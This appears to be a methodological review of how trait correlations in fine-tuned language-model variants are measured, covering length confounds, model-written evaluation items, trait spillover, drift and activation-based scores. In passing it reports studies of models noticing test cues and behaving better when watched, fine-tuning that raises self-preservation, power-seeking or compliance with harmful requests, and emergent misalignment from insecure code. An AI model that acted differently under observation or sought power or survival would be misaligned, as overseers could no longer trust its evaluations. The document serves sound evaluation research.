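Regression can adjust for length while using all the replies unchanged. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win a comparison if both answers were equally long. *NoeVera* (2026) similarly regresses rubric scores on the logarithm of length and compares systems at 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not change any rankings.

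Regression is weak here because its slope includes the effects of everything that tends to come with length. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) presents evidence that the extra text in fine-tuned models' replies carries information rather than just repetition, in which case adjusting for length would also penalise useful content. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates its slope by giving two models three prompts that call for different amounts of detail. This prevents differences between models from being mistaken for effects of length, but a model that writes more on request will usually add content too.

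### When length belongs to the trait

Controlling for length is a mistake when length is part of the trait. In the study by Contreras, word count correlates at 0.87 with the judges' verbosity ratings, so it accounts for about 76% of the variance in those ratings. Removing that variance would leave a score that hardly measures verbosity.

Adjusting for length can be a mistake when the trait itself affects length. Caveats take up space, so training a variant to be more cautious may lengthen its replies. The adjustment would then remove part of the real change in caution.

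The adjustment can even create a correlation. Suppose that caution and sycophancy are unrelated, but both lengthen replies, one by adding warnings and the other by adding compliments. If each correlates at 0.60 with length, the partial correlation is

(0 − 0.60 × 0.60) / 0.64 = −0.56

A researcher who controlled for length would report a strong trade-off between two unrelated traits.

In the first example, the formula gives 0.22 whether the judge rewarded length or the two traits made the replies longer, but if the traits did, the original 0.50 is correct. The padding test can help to distinguish these cases because it changes length without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a variant writes replies twice as long as the original model's and scores 9 points higher on sycophancy. If padding the original replies to twice their length raises their score by 4 points, the judge's response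 to length probably accounts for about 4 of the 9. If padding makes no difference, there is no reason to adjust the score for length.

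## Items and scenarios written by language models

Fine-tuning can change both the style of a variant's replies and how it reacts to the style of a question. This matters when one language model has written the questions for every trait, because its habits of phrasing and plot are then part of the method. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) reports that about 45% of the safety benchmarks in one large database have model-written items.

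An early example is the collection in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as covering more than 100 categories of behaviour, with 1,000 model-written items in each. One part, on risks from advanced AI, has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, including the desire for power, wealth and survival. People wrote about a third of these questions, a language model wrote the rest, and crowd workers checked a sample.

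### A shared direction for the trait answer

A model that writes yes-or-no items may tend to present the trait as an offer, such as "Would you like control of the budget?" Suppose that "Yes" is therefore the trait answer in 70% of the items for power-seeking and 70% of those for sycophancy. Fine-tuning then makes a variant say "Yes" 20 percentage points more often to every item, without changing either trait. Its score on each trait rises by

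0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 20 = 8 points

With half the items keyed each way, the gains and losses cancel, as they do in a balanced questionnaire. Without balance, the false correlation can be substantial. If two unrelated traits each contribute a standard deviation of 10 points to their own scores across variants, and the readiness to say "Yes" contributes a standard deviation of 8 points to both, the scores correlate at 8² / (8² + 10²) = 0.39.

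Balanced keying works less well for rare traits. Suppose the original model says "Yes" to 10% of the forward-keyed items and 95% of the reverse-keyed ones. A variant that says "Yes" more often can gain 20 points on the forward-keyed items but lose at most 5 on the reverse-keyed ones, so its score on a balanced set rises by at least 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal the difference.

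Tan and colleagues found a related imbalance when they added trait directions to the activations of two models. Although they had balanced the answer labels in the data they used to calculate the directions, in many datasets the effect on an item still depended heavily on which label ("Yes" or "No", A or B) marked the trait answer.

The content of an answer can also show that it is the desirable one. In one power-seeking item from the Perez collection, the answer that counts against the trait praises human input. If similar reassuring phrases mark the desirable answer in several trait sets, a variant that has learned to favour such phrases will score better on all of those sets, even if the researcher has balanced the labels.

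*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) reports results that models' ability to recognise the better answer could explain. Rankings of five developers agreed fairly well (Kendall's W = 0.527) across 14 scales where one end represents a failing, such as sycophancy or overconfidence. Real differences in training would produce the same pattern. On three scales with no better end, W was 0.289 and not significant, but with so few scales, a W of 0.527 would not have been significant either. Bosnjakovic also reversed one scale and generated new items for it. The developers kept their order, so the direction of the scale did not create the ranking, but the better answers may have been equally easy to recognise in both versions.

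### What an audit of the Perez items found

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compares human-written and model-written questions in the 16 risk categories. If both kinds measured the same traits equally well, a model should show each trait at similar rates on both. The rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

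Part of that 63-point gap could be a scoring error, because the audit also found inverted answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking. If only one of the two power-seeking sets had an inverted key and the comparison did not correct for it, the real gap would be 13 points. Inverted keys also reverse the sign of a trait's correlation with every correctly keyed trait, but they do not affect the correlation between two traits that both have inverted keys.

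The average gap differed between the two models, so the choice of writer can affect how models compare. Two models are too few to show whether that choice also affects how traits correlate.

The audit suggests that topic was one cause of the gap in response rates. A simple classifier could separate the human-written and model-written power-seeking questions with 99% accuracy. The gap fell to 2–3 points when a newer model rewrote the sets, but only after the researchers told it to cover the topics of the human-written questions. The sets also differed in format, since every human-written question ended with "Answer:" and none of the model-written ones did.

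A few model-written items had hints such as "CORRECT" beside an answer option, and some questions appeared more than ten times. If the items for several traits contain such hints, a model variant that has become more inclined to follow them will have shifted scores on all of those traits.

### Repeated plots and signs of a test

Suppose a language model writes the test scenarios and sets a third of them in a start-up with an overconfident founder. A variant of the tested model trained to give blunt business advice may seem less sycophantic, more cautious and less agreeable, even if its behavior is unchanged in all other settings. Adding more items with the same plot will not average out this effect.

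Language models are known to repeat themselves when they receive the same request many times. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) measured redundancy of 4% for packaging ideas, 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 34% for exam questions, which are probably the closest to trait items. After 200 batches, the packaging ideas formed only two clusters, compared with 17 to 19 when the prompt changed during the run. However, the number of clusters depends on the clustering program's settings, and under one setting the unchanged prompt produced more clusters than the changing one.

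A model's texts can also resemble each other across topics. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models each write 200 texts for translation tests, with instructions to vary topic, length and style. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 for overlap with its own texts on other topics and about 32 with the other two models' texts. Xu and colleagues consider this resemblance minimal in widely used languages, so it may be weak in English trait items.

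Content varies between generators in English too. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour. Petrova and Burden used it for part of their benchmark. When different models wrote political scenarios, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 produced the most with a Democratic slant.

In tests with several turns, the choice of model to play the user also affects scores. Gupta and colleagues had each of four models play the user in conversations with a model instructed to become increasingly peppy. On a ten-point scale, the instructed model scored only about 1 point higher than an ordinary one when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points higher when the other three did.

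Artificial scenarios can also contain cues that they are tests. If fine-tuning makes some variants better at noticing these cues, or more inclined to behave well when they do, their scores will improve on every trait whose scenarios contain them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updates a tool in which one model audits another through simulated conversations. It distinguishes cues that the task requires, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, from avoidable ones, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obviously planted temptations.

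To reduce the avoidable cues, Anthropic revised the scenario instructions and added a classifier that requests a rewrite when the auditor's behaviour is unrealistic. These changes led to a median reduction of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Several models also took less unprompted initiative, apparently because they missed the subtler temptations. Making a test more realistic can therefore also change the trait score.

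*EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that some generator effects are small. The model that wrote the replies accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in how much coding conversations looked like tests to judge models. When the judges replaced those replies with their own, the figure fell to 1.0%. But the users' requests were the same in both conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence about scenarios written entirely by a model.

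### A filter for overlapping content

The content of one trait can also leak into another trait's items. Consider a caution item in which the user writes, "I'm putting my savings into my cousin's restaurant, and I need you to back me on this." A reply that simply encourages the user counts as reckless, but it is also sycophantic. Hunter and colleagues tried to remove such overlap before they tested their variants. Each of their questions had two reference answers, one expressing the trait strongly and one weakly. Their procedure had five stages:

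1. They checked that the judge returned no score for questions and answers that were clearly irrelevant to a trait.
2. The judge scored every reference answer on all the other traits.
3. They removed questions whose two answers differed by more than a threshold on more than one unintended trait.
4. A model rewrote the removed questions, and they kept the version that touched other traits least.
5. A model wrote new questions, with the surviving ones as examples, until each set was back to its full size.

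Suppose the threshold is 30 points. The cautious answer to the restaurant question scores 25 for sycophancy and the reckless one 70, a gap of 45. The gap is 20 on agreeableness and smaller on every other unintended trait. The filter keeps the question because the gap exceeds the threshold on only one unintended trait. In principle, every caution question could also measure sycophancy, and the filter would still keep them all.

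Smaller overlaps can persist in the average. If each caution question had a 20-point gap on sycophancy in the same direction, none would reach the threshold, but the average over 100 questions would still have a 20-point gap.

The filter also compares only the two reference answers. A variant may refuse or write three times as much, so the filter does not show how its reply would score on other traits. The filter does not check for repeated plots or signs of a test, and the last stage could make these more common because the new questions imitate the surviving ones.

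Removing questions can also remove a real correlation between traits. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are intrinsically related. Suppose half of the power-seeking questions concern gaining influence and half concern avoiding shutdown, while self-preservation consists only of avoiding shutdown. If the two tendencies are unrelated and equally variable, power-seeking and self-preservation scores correlate at 1/√2, or about 0.71, ignoring error. If the filter removes the shutdown questions from the power-seeking set, the correlation falls to zero even though the models haven't changed, because the power-seeking score now covers only gaining influence.

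The filter removes questions that touch more than one unintended trait, so removal is most likely where several traits overlap. A question about secretly acquiring servers to avoid shutdown could involve power-seeking, self-preservation and resource acquisition, all among the 24 traits. Whichever of these it was written to measure, it would also touch the other two and could be removed. The filter may therefore hide a broad tendency shared by several traits while leaving an overlap between just two. Researchers could check for this by keeping the removed questions as a separate set and calculating the trait correlations with and without them.

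### Other generators, human writers and blind labels

Crossing generators with traits means having at least two models each write items for every trait. A researcher can then treat the generators as methods and correlate caution on one model's items with sycophancy on the other's. Using several generators is not enough if each writes for different topics. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used one model to write the scenarios for four topics and another for the remaining three. The characteristic patterns of model families appeared with both writers, which suggests that they don't depend on a single writer, but any difference between the two groups of topics could come from the writers.

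*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three generators, each for about a third of its scenarios, because they differed in style and favoured different topics. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally score higher on benchmarks they wrote themselves, so crossing generators also helps when the respondents come from different companies. Variants of one model mostly share any such advantage, unless some were fine-tuned on text from the generator.

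Different generators may still produce similar items. In *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), different models' responses to the same open-ended request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is too easy. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between responses that answered the same request with different ideas, so the request itself accounts for much of the similarity.

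Schaeffer and colleagues still found some convergence across models, with a river appearing in 80.5% of the metaphors for time they collected from 15 models. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse, which suggests varying the instructions for trait items as well as the model that writes them.

Human-written anchor items can reveal habits that all the generators share. A researcher can write a small set for each trait in the same format as the model-written items, then check whether the variants rank similarly on both sets. Human items are not necessarily better, since an LLM judge in the audit of the Perez collection gave the human-written questions an average quality of 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1. Small sets also give imprecise scores. With 20 yes-or-no items, the standard error of a variant's score can reach 11 percentage points.

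To check for leaked content, people can label items blind, reading each one without knowing its intended trait and marking every trait on the full list that a reply could reveal. Ye and colleagues note that researchers rarely check whether model-written items cover the intended trait. Petrova and Burden did ask raters how well 100 scenarios tested the claimed behaviour, and the average rating was 4.17 out of 5. But those raters knew which behaviour the scenarios were meant to test, which makes it easy to overlook a second trait. Blind labels also let a researcher set aside items that fit two traits instead of deleting them.

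Crossing generators is the most useful of the three for estimating correlations between traits, because it provides correlations between different traits measured by different methods. But it cannot correct an overlap that both generators reproduce. If both tend to write caution items in which a user demands approval, caution and sycophancy will correlate across generators too, so the items need blind labels before anyone interprets that correlation.

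## Changes shared by all fine-tuned variants

Even with well-written items, a correlation depends on which respondents are in the sample. Researchers who compare released models have to accept the models' existing differences in size, training data and developer. When researchers fine-tune variants of one model, they choose what to train each variant to do, and this choice partly creates the correlations.

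Suppose that training for caution raises a variant's caution score by 2 points and its sycophancy score by 1, and that both scores otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of the variants receive this training, the two scores correlate at

2q / √((1 + 4q) × (1 + q)), where q = p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0.07 when 1 of the 24 variants is caution-trained and 0.32 when 12 are, although the training has the same effect in both cases.

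Researchers can avoid choosing the training targets by collecting variants that other people made. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 variants of two models from Hugging Face and measured how their compliance with harmful requests had changed. But a correlation across such a collection would still depend on what people chose to train, and one person may upload several similar variants.

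### The effect of one trait on 23 others

Measuring the effect of training directly avoids this dependence on the mix of variants. Hunter and colleagues did so with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced each of their 24 traits in up to four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- eight example answers in the prompt
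- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce 50 demonstration answers
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely

Not every method suited every model, so the researchers used ten combinations of model and method. Each combination had 24 runs, one for each trait, for a total of 240. The results for each combination form a matrix with a row for each induced trait and a column for each measured trait. The 24 diagonal cells show the effect on the targeted trait, and the other 552 show spillover.

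For a model M and an induction method E, the spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = L_B(M after inducing A with E) − L_B(M)

L_B is the average, over the test questions for B, of

ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)) / σ_B

Here s is the judge's score from 0 to 100. The divisor σ_B is the standard deviation of the logarithms for trait B across the original model and all its versions made with the same induction method. The logarithm stretches both ends of the scale, where scores have little room to move. If σ_B is 2, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.20 and a rise from 88 to 98 counts as 0.86.

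Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 runs that did not shift the target trait by at least 0.2. Including variants trained toward the opposite of a trait, 237 runs were successful. In a typical run, the average off-target change was about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait (median ratio 0.27). Some effects were much larger. Averaged over the three models, training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

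Spillover between two traits can be stronger in one direction than the other. Supervised fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, whereas fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Across all pairs, the effect of supervised fine-tuning for one trait on another poorly predicted the reverse effect (rank correlation 0.18). Correlating the two traits across variants would hide this asymmetry by merging both effects into one number.

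### Agreement between models and induction methods

The best predictor of spillover from supervised fine-tuning was spillover from the same fine-tuning on the other two models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. On the same model, the correlation was 0.58 with spillover from a system prompt and 0.42 with spillover from GRPO. Example answers in the prompt predicted it well for the base version of Qwen (0.67) but poorly for the instruction-tuned version (0.16).

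The agreement of 0.71 doesn't prove that the traits are linked the same way inside all three models, because all three learned from the same demonstrations. If the demonstrations of cooperation were blunt, every model would learn bluntness along with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations never express one trait alone. Training for cooperation lowered agreeableness by 0.52, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest, and blunt demonstrations are one possible reason.

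GRPO needs no demonstrations, since the model learns from its own answers. The weaker match of 0.42 therefore suggests that some of the spillover from supervised fine-tuning comes from the demonstrations. Noise from single training runs lowers this figure but can't fully explain it, because GRPO runs on different models had the same kind of noise and still agreed at 0.63.

### Three clusters of traits

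To look for groups of traits that change together, Hunter and colleagues applied factor analysis to 19 of the traits. They analysed each of the three models separately and treated its 73 to 89 altered versions as respondents. Three clusters accounted for about half the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and caring about the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end
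- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The clusters were very similar in all three models. Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two factors have the same pattern of loadings, was at least 0.92 for every cluster in every model. For shuffled data, it rarely exceeded 0.58.

Much of the evidence for these clusters comes from models that were not fine-tuned. For Qwen3.5-9B, 41 of the 89 respondents are the original model with a different prompt. An analysis of the supervised fine-tuning runs alone supported only one or two factors. This is weak evidence against a third factor, because there were only 14 to 18 such runs per model for 19 traits. Still, the three clusters may not describe fine-tuned variants as well as they describe the mixed sample.

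### Inducing a trait and measuring it

In a multitrait-multimethod design, a method is a way of measuring traits. The four induction methods instead produce new respondents, so they add rows to a table of scores, not columns. Campbell and Fiske's design requires at least two measures of each trait. Hunter and colleagues have one, the score that a single judge model gave to free-form replies, so every correlation in their factor analysis is between different traits measured by the same method.

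If the judge scored bold, enthusiastic replies higher on narcissism, risk affinity and sycophancy, any prompt or training that made replies bolder would raise all three scores in any of the models. The first cluster would then appear under all four induction methods and replicate across models, even if the three traits were unrelated. The factor analysis used here also keeps the factors uncorrelated, so a judge preference that affected all the trait scores could be spread across the three clusters instead of appearing as a separate factor.

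Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict spillover from known correlations between human traits, and the predictions matched the results of supervised fine-tuning at 0.32. The resemblance to human personality may not count against this explanation, because a judge trained on human writing may also associate narcissism with power-seeking and could score replies accordingly.

In the GRPO runs, the same judge also supplied the training reward, which was its score for each answer on the targeted trait. A variant could therefore learn any feature that raised this score, including features unrelated to the trait. If such a feature also raised the judge's score on another trait, training on either trait would raise the scores on both. GRPO spillover was in fact much more symmetrical than spillover from supervised fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.18. A real link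 between the traits could also produce symmetrical spillover, so a different measure of behaviour is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

The apparent spillover can depend a good deal on the measure. In *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), Meng, Cong and colleagues tested 32 models that had received a defence against one safety, fairness or privacy risk. Of 166 tests on other risks, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. Some of these side effects did not appear when the researchers asked direct questions, only under stronger tests such as attempts to extract private data.

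### Drift

Some changes occur whichever trait the researcher targets. Hunter and colleagues call these changes drift and estimate it for each trait as the average spillover from training on the other traits. They also fine-tuned three copies of each model on neutral datasets, built like the others but without a target trait. The table shows three of the larger changes in Qwen3.5-9B, in the same units as spillover.

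| Trait | Drift | Change after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

A forecast that ignored the target and predicted only drift matched the spillover from supervised fine-tuning at 0.58, just as closely as the system prompt did. Part of the 0.71 agreement between models could therefore come from similar drift in all of them.

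Drift has a less obvious effect on correlations across variants. If every variant drifts by the same amount, the correlations don't change at all. Drift matters when some variants drift further than others, perhaps because they trained for longer. If D_A and D_B are the average drift on two traits, and a is the amount of drift in a variant relative to the average, drift adds

D_A × D_B × var(a)

to the covariance between the traits. Suppose that a has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the scores otherwise vary independently with the same standard deviation. With the drift values in the table, claiming sentience and caring about the user would correlate at −0.41, although neither trait influences the other.

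Some evidence suggests that models differ in how much training changes them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect medical advice, that can make a model misbehave far outside the training topic. They measured changes in eight kinds of misbehaviour, and a single component accounted for 77.5% of the variance in those changes. All eight kinds contributed to that component in the same direction.

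Before this analysis, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average across the models, so the component mostly reflects differences between models. The average change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. A component like this could arise because some models change a lot and others hardly at all. To learn about variants of one model, researchers would have to subtract each model's average instead and compare the effects of different datasets.

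### Estimating drift with neutral fine-tunes

Average spillover is an imperfect estimate of drift because it depends on the list of traits. The 24 traits include narcissism, spitefulness, punitiveness and power-seeking, and training for any of these might really make a model care less about the user. Suppose 6 of the 23 possible targets raise compliance with harmful requests by 1 and the other 17 have no effect. For one of those 17, the average over the other 22 targets is 6/22, or 0.27, and subtracting it would make that target appear to lower compliance by 0.27.

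Neutral fine-tunes avoid this problem. The effect specific to a target is

score after training on the target − average score after neutral training

The original model's score is no longer part of the calculation, so an error in it can't be mistaken for an effect of training. In the table above, neutral training moved the three traits only a fifth to a third as far as the average spillover. Across all 24 traits and three models, the two estimates of drift correlated at 0.46, so they partly agree but can't be used interchangeably.

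Neutral data always carries traits from whoever or whatever wrote it. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models, and its traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B's answers, 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini's and 0.38 for Nemotron's. Some correlation is automatic because the researchers subtracted the same original Llama scores from both sets of scores, and they considered 0.38 no better than chance. Still, the results suggest that the same model should write the neutral and targeted data. The answers should also be similar in length, so that reply length does not affect the comparison.

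Controls that match the harmful training more closely isolate a narrower effect. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The average change across all their controls was −0.023, compared with 0.233 after the harmful training. The small change in the controls may not mean that drift is negligible, because the measure counted only clearly bad replies and the original models almost never showed some of the behaviours. A mild change in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

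The one large exception was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which changed by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was the only control dataset that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Apparently harmless training can therefore produce a substantial change, at least in one model.

Meng and colleagues checked four of the side effects they had found against neutral controls, which were matched to the defence in the amount of updating. The controls did not reproduce the increases in risk, so general effects of fine-tuning can't fully explain those four cases. However, the researchers had selected the cases because the risk had increased.

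### Noise in the controls

A single neutral run is an unreliable baseline. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals as their favourite during training on neutral number sequences or solutions to maths problems. The average change was close to zero, but the probabilities for individual animals rose, fell or briefly spiked. Probabilities fluctuated most for animals the model already favoured, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 between initial probability and later variation. Part of this relationship arises because a probability near zero has little room to fall. The irregular changes are a reason to compare targeted and neutral variants after the same amount of training and to average several neutral runs.

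Results from targeted runs also vary with the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds, and subtracted one result from the other to remove the general effects of coding data. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference on a ten-point alignment scale was 0.99 with one seed (not statistically significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant). Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds. Hunter and colleagues used one seed for each targeted run, so any single cell in their matrices could change noticeably if they repeated the training.

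Subtracting a noisy control can even create a correlation. Suppose each variant has its own matched control. Two unrelated traits each have a variance of 1 across variants and 0.5 across controls, and the control scores for the two traits correlate at 0.6. The control's deviations enter both of the variant's corrected scores, which then correlate at

(0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.20

Using the same controls for every variant avoids this false correlation, because it subtracts the same amount from every score on a trait. If the training prompts differ too much to share controls, averaging several runs of each matched control reduces the correlation.

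### When to subtract drift

Suppose that training for caution raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.70, and that neutral training raises it by 0.50. A researcher studying whether caution and compliance are linked should subtract the 0.50, leaving 0.20 that is specific to caution. But a developer deciding whether to release the variant needs the full 0.70, because users will encounter all of the added compliance, including the part that other training would also have caused.

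Drift may be a real change in traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, it had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the instruction-tuned model. Part of this correlation arises because both changes are measured from the same instruction-tuned model, but it was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues controlled for that model's scores. They suggest that further fine-tuning may undo some of the character that post-training gave the model. If so, a variant that loses more of that character may really become both less caring and more compliant. Adjusting for the amount of drift would hide this joint change, but it would help show whether changing one trait causes the other to change.

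Neutral variants can't show whether drift is real, because the same judge scores them. If all fine-tuning shortens replies and the judge scores short replies as less caring, caring about the user will appear to fall in every variant, including the neutral ones. Scoring the original model and the neutral variants with a second method would test this. For example, human raters could judge how well each model responds to a user's stated needs, using replies of similar length. If the neutral variants also score lower with this method, the fall in caring is probably real, and subtracting it would remove part of the effect of fine-tuning.

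## Internal activations as a further method

Researchers can score variants from their internal activations without using a judge in the final step. The score is how far a variant's activations lie along a trait direction, and calculating it involves no answer options, rating scale or rubric. How independent the scores are of other methods depends mostly on how the researcher built the direction.

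### From contrasting examples to a score

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for every word fragment. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used these vectors to build directions for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. For each trait, such as joyful versus miserable, they followed four steps:

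1. They had the model play fictional characters from both ends of the trait in ten scenarios, which gave up to 150 replies per end.
2. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100, and they kept only clear examples, with scores above 70 or below 30.
3. They averaged the layer-20 vectors over each reply, then over all the replies for each end.
4. They subtracted one average from the other.

For caution, the direction d and its unit-length version u would be

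d = average vector of cautious replies − average vector of reckless replies

u = d / |d|

where |d| is the length of d. The score of a variant is the projection of its average vector on neutral prompts:

score = (average vector of the variant) · u

The dot means to multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add the results. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the cautious and reckless averages were (4, 1) and (1, −3). Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). If the original model averages (2, 1) on neutral prompts, its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A variant that averages (3, 2) scores 3.4, so it has moved 1.4 units toward caution.

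This last step doesn't use an answer format, but format can still affect the scores through the examples. If the judge in step 2 accepts mostly long replies as cautious, the direction will partly represent length. A direction built from multiple-choice answers would partly represent option labels instead. When the examples for every trait share such a feature, it adds shared method variance to the activation scores.

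The wording of the contrasting prompts can also change how traits relate to each other. Geng and colleagues compared the similarities among their directions with the correlations among people's ratings of fictional characters. With the same model and the same 220 traits, the two patterns matched at 0.775 when the prompts named both a character and a trait, and at 0.635 when they named the trait alone.

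Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, report a possible example of leakage from the prompts. They built directions for sycophancy and the six traits of HEXACO, a personality scheme that includes honesty-humility. The sycophancy direction aligned most strongly with extraversion. It also aligned with honesty-humility, even though HEXACO associates flattery with low honesty-humility. The researchers suggest that modesty could explain this, but a polite style shared by both sets of examples could also explain it. They plan to vary the language and style of their examples to reduce such overlap.

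When one model writes the contrasting prompts for every trait, the traits share another source of method variance. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a frontier model to write the prompts for 240 traits. *PERSONA* (2026) replaced the model that wrote its prompts with smaller ones and found that the resulting directions were still effective at changing behaviour. This suggests that the individual directions don't depend heavily on which model writes the prompts, but the correlations between traits still could.

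### A shared axis in 24 fine-tuned models

Hunter and colleagues used activations to compare fine-tuned models directly, without building trait directions from contrasting examples. They took 24 variants of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned toward a different trait, and measured how far each variant's average layer-31 vector on 50 neutral prompts had moved from the base model's. The experiment used an earlier version of their data, with a somewhat different list of traits and six behavioural factors instead of the three clusters in their main results.

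Hunter and colleagues compared these movements by their cosines. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. All 276 cosines between pairs of variants were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. They attribute this largely to a shared axis of movement that carried about 52% of each direction's norm.

A shared axis is enough to make cosines positive. Scale each direction to length 1 and divide it into a shared part and a part specific to the variant:

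d_i = s × g + r_i

Here g is the shared axis, also of length 1, s is the length of the shared part, and r_i is at right angles to g. The cosine between two variants' directions is then

s² + r_i · r_j

The appendix gives the 52% as a share of the norm (length), so s = 0.52 and s² = 0.27. If the specific parts are unrelated, their dot product is zero and the cosine is 0.27. Some researchers instead report shares of the squared norm, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole vector. If the 52% were a share of the squared norm, s² and the cosine would both be 0.52. The observed range is compatible with either cosine.

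Whether the 52% refers to norm or squared norm affects how to interpret the absence of negative cosines. If two variants' specific parts were equal in length and exactly opposite, the cosine between the variants would be 2s² − 1, where s is the shared part's fraction of the norm. The appendix states that the 52% refers to norm, which gives −0.46, so uniformly positive cosines are some evidence against exact opposites. If it referred to squared norm, the cosine would be +0.04, and even exactly opposite training effects would produce no negative values.

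Hunter and colleagues therefore removed the shared axis before looking for opposites. Trait pairs that their behavioural factors predicted to be opposite, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were still no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). Empathy was the only one of the six behavioural factors to reappear in the activations above chance. Results at layers 18 and 27 were consistent with those at layer 31.

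This could mean that the other factors came from the judge rather than the models. But neutral prompts may elicit little of what a variant has learned. A variant trained to seek power might process a request to plan a day trip much as the base model does. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the behavioural factors, and it does not directly test the three clusters from the later data.

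A shared axis can also make trait scores correlate when the trait directions themselves are at right angles. Suppose the caution and sycophancy directions have a cosine of zero with each other but 0.3 with the shared axis. If variants differ along the shared axis with a standard deviation of 5 and along every other direction with a standard deviation of 1, then

variance of each score = 0.09 × 25 + 0.91 × 1 = 3.16

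covariance = 0.09 × 25 − 0.09 × 1 = 2.16

The scores correlate at 2.16 / 3.16 = 0.68. A researcher who checked only the cosine between the two trait directions would miss the problem.

Removing the shared axis from both trait directions fixes this example, but the axis may also reflect real changes in traits, such as a partial loss of the character that post-training gave the model. Anthropic reports that when three models played 275 characters, their activations varied most with how closely the character resembled a helpful assistant. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making all its trait directions orthogonal made them much less effective at changing behaviour, so its method separates only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

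### Self-ratings and activations in the same conversations

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used both methods to measure four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They had each of eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, hold 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, they calculated the reply's score along each state's direction and asked the model, in separate copies of the conversation, to rate each state from 0 to 9.

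The table gives the correlations between different states within each method. The activation scores come from the reply before the rating question, and the researchers adjusted both sets of correlations for changes over the conversation.

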